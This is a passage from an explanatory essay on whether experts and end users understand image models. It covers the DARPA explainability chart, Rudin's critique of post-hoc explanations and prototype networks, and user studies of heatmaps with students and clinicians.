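Attention breaks the assumption of locality, because it lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For a U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² over 100 pictures fell to 0.77. The formula for the perfect denoiser, which only copies training images, reached 0.48 on the same pictures, so even a wrong theory can score well above zero. In the most common case, the network's picture resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often with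 a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

Later studies extend the approach. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) cites work that sets the patch size from image statistics and produces capable local models for images up to moderately large sizes. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion transformers. It describes attention as selecting and combining the relevant patches, and the layers after it as predicting a clean patch from the result.

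### A short rule with a long list of patches

A deep network's behaviour is usually hard to describe, but Kamb and Ganguli found a two-line formula that predicts most of what these diffusion networks generate. The networks have many nonlinear layers, as VGG-16 does. Kamb and Ganguli derived the formula by working out what a network with these properties should learn, without labelling what individual units do.

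The formula is short, but nobody could apply it by hand. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 pixels each, so estimating a single pixel requires comparing its surroundings with about 51 million patches. An expert can understand the formula and use it to explain why a generated image has a third trouser leg, but needs a computer to predict a particular image.

Deleting a training image's patches from the sum and running the formula again also gives an answer to the leave-one-out question without retraining. The answer is exact for the formula but approximate for the network. It can differ from pixel to pixel, since neighbouring parts of a mosaic may come from different images.

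None of this carries over directly to GANs, because the derivation depends on the squared error that diffusion models minimise, whereas a GAN's generator learns only through its discriminator. No comparable formula yet predicts individual images from the large text-to-image models, which rely on attention and work on compressed images.

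## Whether experts and application specialists understand these models

Only a test with people can show whether an explanation helps anyone understand a network. This applies to Kamb and Ganguli's formula, which predicts most of what a small diffusion network generates, and to heatmaps, named units and lists of training images. The best-known ranking of models by how well people understand them did not come from such a test.

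### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Its slides for researchers seeking funding, David Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), include a chart of learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha describe the pattern in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019): methods such as deep learning often perform best and are the least explainable, while decision trees are the most explainable and the least accurate.

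The slides label the chart "notional", meaning it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements. It has entries for neural nets, support vector machines, random forests and several kinds of statistical model, but none for CNNs or GANs.

The same slides contain a plan for measuring explanations, and it separates several things that people often lump together:

- **Satisfaction** is how clear and useful users say an explanation is.
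- **Mental model** is how well users understand the system, for example whether they can predict what it will do.
- **Task performance** is whether users make better decisions with the explanation.
- **Trust** is whether users rely on the system when they should and not when they shouldn't.

Gunning and Aha say that measuring these requires experiments with people, and that it would be convenient if software could do it instead. The programme's teams were to compare users who got full explanations with users who got partial ones or none. The positions on the chart are not based on any such experiment.

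Later publications repeated the ranking with small changes. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) combined several published versions into one in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*. In the combined ranking, deep neural networks are the least explainable, followed by ensembles such as random forests, then support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression. They note that the versions largely agree, but that nobody had confirmed the order with end users. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also state, citing earlier work, that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency.

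*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) contrasts CNNs and recurrent networks with decision trees, which give a clear set of rules. It bases this contrast on the networks' millions of parameters, nonlinear steps and representations that are hard to break down into rules. These are reasons to expect that people will struggle to understand the networks, but they don't show how much people struggle.

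Neither the DARPA chart nor Herm and colleagues' combined version includes GANs, so putting GANs at the bottom of the ranking is an extrapolation.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She objects that the DARPA chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

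Rudin's main argument is that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out the part of model building in which developers look at the results, find errors in the data and try again. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which is easier with a model they can understand.

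Independent evidence from tabular data supports this. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The best opaque method, random forests, was on average less than 5% more accurate than the best transparent one.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much more difficult to define there. For images, she makes the more modest claim that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

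Rudin also argues against post-hoc explanations in general. If an explanation matched the original model completely, she writes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are.

This is a strong argument against simpler stand-in models that try to reproduce all of a network's behaviour, but a weaker one against explanations that cover only part of it. For example, Bau and colleagues report that removing 20 units from a CNN nearly destroys its ability to recognise ski resorts. That statement is accurate even though it doesn't describe the rest of the network, but readers may mistake it for a complete account.

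Rudin uses a photograph of a Siberian husky to show how little the location of the evidence can explain. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". She adds that researchers often show only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't see that the wrong label has a similar one.

### Prototype networks

The alternative for images that Rudin helped to develop is a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. Chen, Li and colleagues, a group that included Rudin, introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and tested it on species of birds and models of cars. The network works like this:

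1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a small grid, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. For each prototype, which is also a list of numbers, the network computes the squared distance d² to every position and keeps the smallest.
3. It turns this distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. The score for each label is a weighted sum of the similarities.

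During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from the training images of its class, so the user can view every prototype as a piece of an actual photograph.

For example, suppose the head of a bird is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a prototype of a cardinal's head, and its wing is at 1 from a prototype of a cardinal's wing. If ε is 0.0001, the similarities are 2.40 and 0.69. If both have a weight of 1, they add 3.09 to the score for "cardinal", and more than three-quarters of that comes from the head. The network computes its score from these similarities, which is not true of a heatmap produced by a separate method.

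The last three steps are easy to follow, but the first is still a CNN, and it determines which patches count as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that changes people can hardly see, including ordinary image compression, could alter how well a patch matched a prototype. A user who sees two similar heads side by side might think the network compares beaks or feathers, even though the match depends partly on compression artefacts.

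A prototype network reduces what needs explaining but does not eliminate it. A user can check the sum of the similarity scores and look at the examples, but has to rely on the convolutional layers' measure of similarity. This is an improvement over an ordinary CNN if the scores roughly match people's own judgments of similarity, which researchers can test.

### What medical students thought of the explanations

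Herm and colleagues asked medical students, recruited online, to rate explanations from different kinds of model. They chose students because experienced clinicians can have strong opinions about medical AI. One survey, with 100 students, was based on a table of 303 patients and 13 features, used to detect heart disease. Another, with 101 students, was based on 3,762 brain scans, about 45% of which showed a tumour.

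Each student saw the kind of explanation that each model naturally provides, such as the branches of a tree, and rated how good it was from 1 to 7. The students did not learn how accurate the models were.

| Model | Median rating, heart data | Median rating, brain scans | Accuracy, heart data | Accuracy, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82.3% | 65.7% |
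| Random forest | 5 | 4 | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 | 84.4% | 89.5% |

The neural network for the brain scans was a CNN with 13 hidden layers, and it came last. The other models formed two groups, with the tree-based models above linear regression and support vector machines. Herm and colleagues conclude that the smooth curve in the published charts is misleading. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, covered four datasets and had already found that the trade-off was "much less gradual" for end users and depended on the situation.

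The students rated the CNN low, though, because they saw no explanation with it. Herm and colleagues hold that a neural network provides none of its own. The rating fairly reflects what a user gets from a CNN without an added explanation, but it can't show whether CNNs are harder to understand than other models once somebody explains them.

The students' preference for the decision tree's explanation also needs some caution, because the tree was too inaccurate to use for this task. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have been right for about 55% of the brain scans. The tree was only slightly better than that, and linear regression was worse. Rudin would presumably reply that the right comparison for images is a prototype network, not a tree that tests single pixels.

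In a third survey, 98 students rated different explanations of the same CNN. Without an explanation, the median rating was again 2. A picture that marked the region relevant to the scan's result got 6, and so did a set of similar scans with their results. A picture of the regions that were not relevant got 5, an example of how changes to the scan would alter the result got 4, and a picture of the areas the model uses in general got 3.

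Ratings of the explanations for a single CNN ranged from 2 to 6, and the best were rated as highly as the decision tree for the heart data. The two surveys had different students, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that students were rating the display at least as much as the model.

A high rating also doesn't mean the explanation was faithful. Herm and colleagues wanted to know which types of explanation users prefer, regardless of whether those types explain the model correctly. They suggest that students liked the marked region because it pointed directly at the tumour. A heatmap that marked the tumour would probably please a student even if the CNN had relied on something else, such as the edge of the skull. In DARPA's terms, the study measured satisfaction. Herm and colleagues say they assume a link with task performance but did not measure it directly.

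### Predicting what a model will do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, ran two studies of 168 people each to measure whether people could predict a model's output. In one, people who worked in schools used a model that predicts whether a student will fail. In the other, people from the property business used a model that predicts whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

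Each participant worked with one "interpretable" model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one "black box", a random forest. About half of the random forests came with SHAP values, which estimate each feature's Shapley value for a given case. For each model, the participant had to predict the model's output from the data for one student or house, and to name the model's most important feature.

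Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, though individual models did differ. Participants were best at predicting the output of a random forest, shown without SHAP values in the school study and with them in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important feature of a decision tree, apparently because many chose the question at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most. In both studies, participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes.

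This is the opposite of what we would expect from the DARPA chart, but the experiment's design somewhat favored the black boxes. Every participant first saw an overview that included a list of each feature's overall importance to the model. For the second task, participants with a random forest could in principle read the answer off that list, while those with a tree also had a diagram that seemed to suggest a different answer. Bell and colleagues think the extra information may have confused people, and they admit that some participants misunderstood the second question.

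Some of the models may still be easier to understand than others, even though the study found no significant difference. With 160 answers per group of models, a study like this can easily miss a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

Medical students in one study gave decision trees the highest ratings, but people in another study who had to use a tree's diagram often misread it. The studies used different people, tasks and displays, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, though, they show that a display can look clear and still be misread, which is a good reason not to treat ratings as a measure of understanding.

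Bell and colleagues did not test any neural networks or images. Their results count against ranking models by type in general, but provide no specific evidence about CNNs or GANs.

### Whether explanations help people predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Participants studied photographs with a classifier's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's labels for new photographs. A control group without heatmaps showed how much people could learn from the labels alone.

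The value of the heatmaps depended on the task. They helped people notice that a classifier separating huskies from wolves relied on the background. They also helped with a classifier that identified leaves by details that non-specialists don't know. They gave no useful advantage in the last task, where people had to work out when a classifier would confuse two similar categories of ImageNet photographs.

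This fits Rudin's point about the husky and the flute. If a classifier relies on the snow behind an animal, the location is nearly the whole explanation. But when it relies on the animal's face whether its answer is right or wrong, the viewer needs to know what it detects there, which a heatmap doesn't show. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual automatic scores for faithfulness poorly predicted how much a method helped people, so a better deletion score, for example, may not mean a more useful explanation.

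*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared Grad-CAM and another heatmap method with two kinds of prototype network, using nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged how likely the prediction was to be correct. In the other, they saw explanations for several labels and tried to pick the correct label.

Explanations made people inclined to believe predictions, even wrong ones. They were also not distinct enough for people to reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The prototype networks, which have interpretability built in, had this problem too. Participants' judgments of which patches were similar often differed from the networks' output, and this evidence from users supports Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism.

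The results of *HIVE* show why trust and understanding need to be measured separately. The explanations would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only whether people's confidence in the classifier increased. But users need to be more confident when the classifier is right and less confident when it is wrong.

Explanations of single units have had similar results. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did well only with the most extreme photographs. All these participants came from the general public, so they lacked the knowledge that a radiologist or botanist would use to interpret a heatmap.

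### Clinicians with right and wrong advice

Medical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to catch a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

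Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points without explanations and about 4 with them. The study also included deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient above a certain age. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Adding heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray reduced this drop only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

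This result matters for the idea that an explanation lets a specialist reject a bad prediction. The bright regions of the heatmaps had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not act on this warning. They may have lacked time, or may not have known that a heatmap in the wrong place is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. The experiment gave them little training, so it doesn't rule out that clinicians could learn to use heatmaps to catch bad predictions.

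In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested radiologists and other physicians with simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. Some explanations marked the relevant region of the image, and others compared the X-ray with typical examples of a disease. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw marked regions made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw comparisons. When the advice was wrong, most physicians followed it with either kind of explanation. Physicians who saw marked regions also accepted or rejected the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

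The marked regions are the kind of explanation that the students in Herm and colleagues' study rated highest. They seem persuasive, which is useful when the model is right, but the evidence that they help people notice its errors is much weaker.

### People who use image generators

None of the studies by Herm, Bell, Colin, Kim or Jabbour and their colleagues included a GAN or a diffusion model, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that application specialists understand GANs less well than other models.

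The experiments with people in *GAN Dissection* and Shen and Zhou's work on GAN directions show that people can find patterns in a generator's pictures, but they don't show that people can predict what the generator will do. A designer using a slider called "sporty" needs to predict how it will change a car it hasn't been tried on, and whether it will also change the road behind the car.

Votes between pairs of generated images don't measure understanding either, because a person can prefer one model's pictures without knowing why a door appears in them. In DARPA's terms, the votes measure satisfaction with the output, not whether the voter has a correct mental model of the generator.

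A simple test could measure how well designers predict a generator's edits. A designer could look at ten pictures before and after a change to the slider, then see a new car and choose which of two edited versions the slider will produce. Guessing would be right half the time. A second group, given only the slider's name, would show how much the examples add, and a third, which had only practised with the slider, would show whether an explanation helps more than experience.

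To test correction, researchers could ask the designer to remove a door from an image of a church, then measure how much the rest of the building changes. They should also test people with prompts alone, since many users never see a slider. With a diffusion model, they would have to keep the starting noise fixed, because some details depend on that noise and nobody can predict them from the prompt alone.

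### What access to the weights adds

The DARPA programme targeted end users, who depend on a system's decisions and have to know when to rely on them. Herm and colleagues warn developers not to confuse the interpretability that experts need to analyse a model with the explanations that end users need for their work. A ranking with a single axis for explainability can't represent both needs.

An expert who has a CNN's weights can switch units off to test an explanation, and can retrain the network if it relies on the wrong thing. So the few experts who have spent a lot of time on a CNN can understand parts of it that a radiologist, who sees only a label and a percentage, cannot.

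Seeing a network's weights doesn't give someone knowledge of the subject, however. A machine-learning expert who finds a unit that responds to a faint shadow on a lung may not know whether the shadow matters medically, while a radiologist may recognise it at once. Fan and colleagues list insufficient human expertise as one reason networks are hard to interpret. As an extreme example, they trained a network on 100,000 binary digits to predict the next digit in a pseudo-random sequence. Even talented physicists know little about the essence of that problem, so it isn't clear what would satisfactorily explain the network's predictions.

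Application specialists can also benefit from the weights without seeing them if an expert builds the right tool, such as Bau and colleagues' painting program. A designer could also flag a GAN's faulty units at least as well as a programmer, because the job only requires spotting flaws in pictures. In both cases, someone first has to access the network's internals.

Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its model's weights secret. Rudin counts a proprietary model as a black box even if its calculations are simple, and notes that companies can profit from keeping it a black box. An independent expert studying the leading image generators is therefore in much the same position as a designer, although the expert may be better at planning comparisons between prompts.

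Even a correct explanation may leave both groups unsure what to do. Garouani and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises trucks partly by their drivers. A heatmap can reveal this, but it doesn't show the developer how to make the model use the truck itself instead. They consider counterfactuals, which show what would change a decision, helpful for end users but not sufficient for developers. A developer could add photographs of parked, empty trucks to the training set, retrain the network and test whether it still relies on the driver. A user without access to the training process can only learn to be careful with the model's results for empty trucks.
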